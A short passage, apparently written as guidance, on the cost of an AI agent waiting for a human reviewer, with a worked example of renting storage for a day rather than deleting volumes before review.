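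Waiting for a reviewer often costs little. If the forty idle volumes cost $400 a month, keeping them another week would cost about $93. But delay can be dangerous when something is already going wrong, so the agent should then take a reversible step first and leave the irreversible one for the reviewer. For example, if a disk is about to fill up and stop a service, the agent can rent more storage for a day and wait for an answer before it deletes anything.
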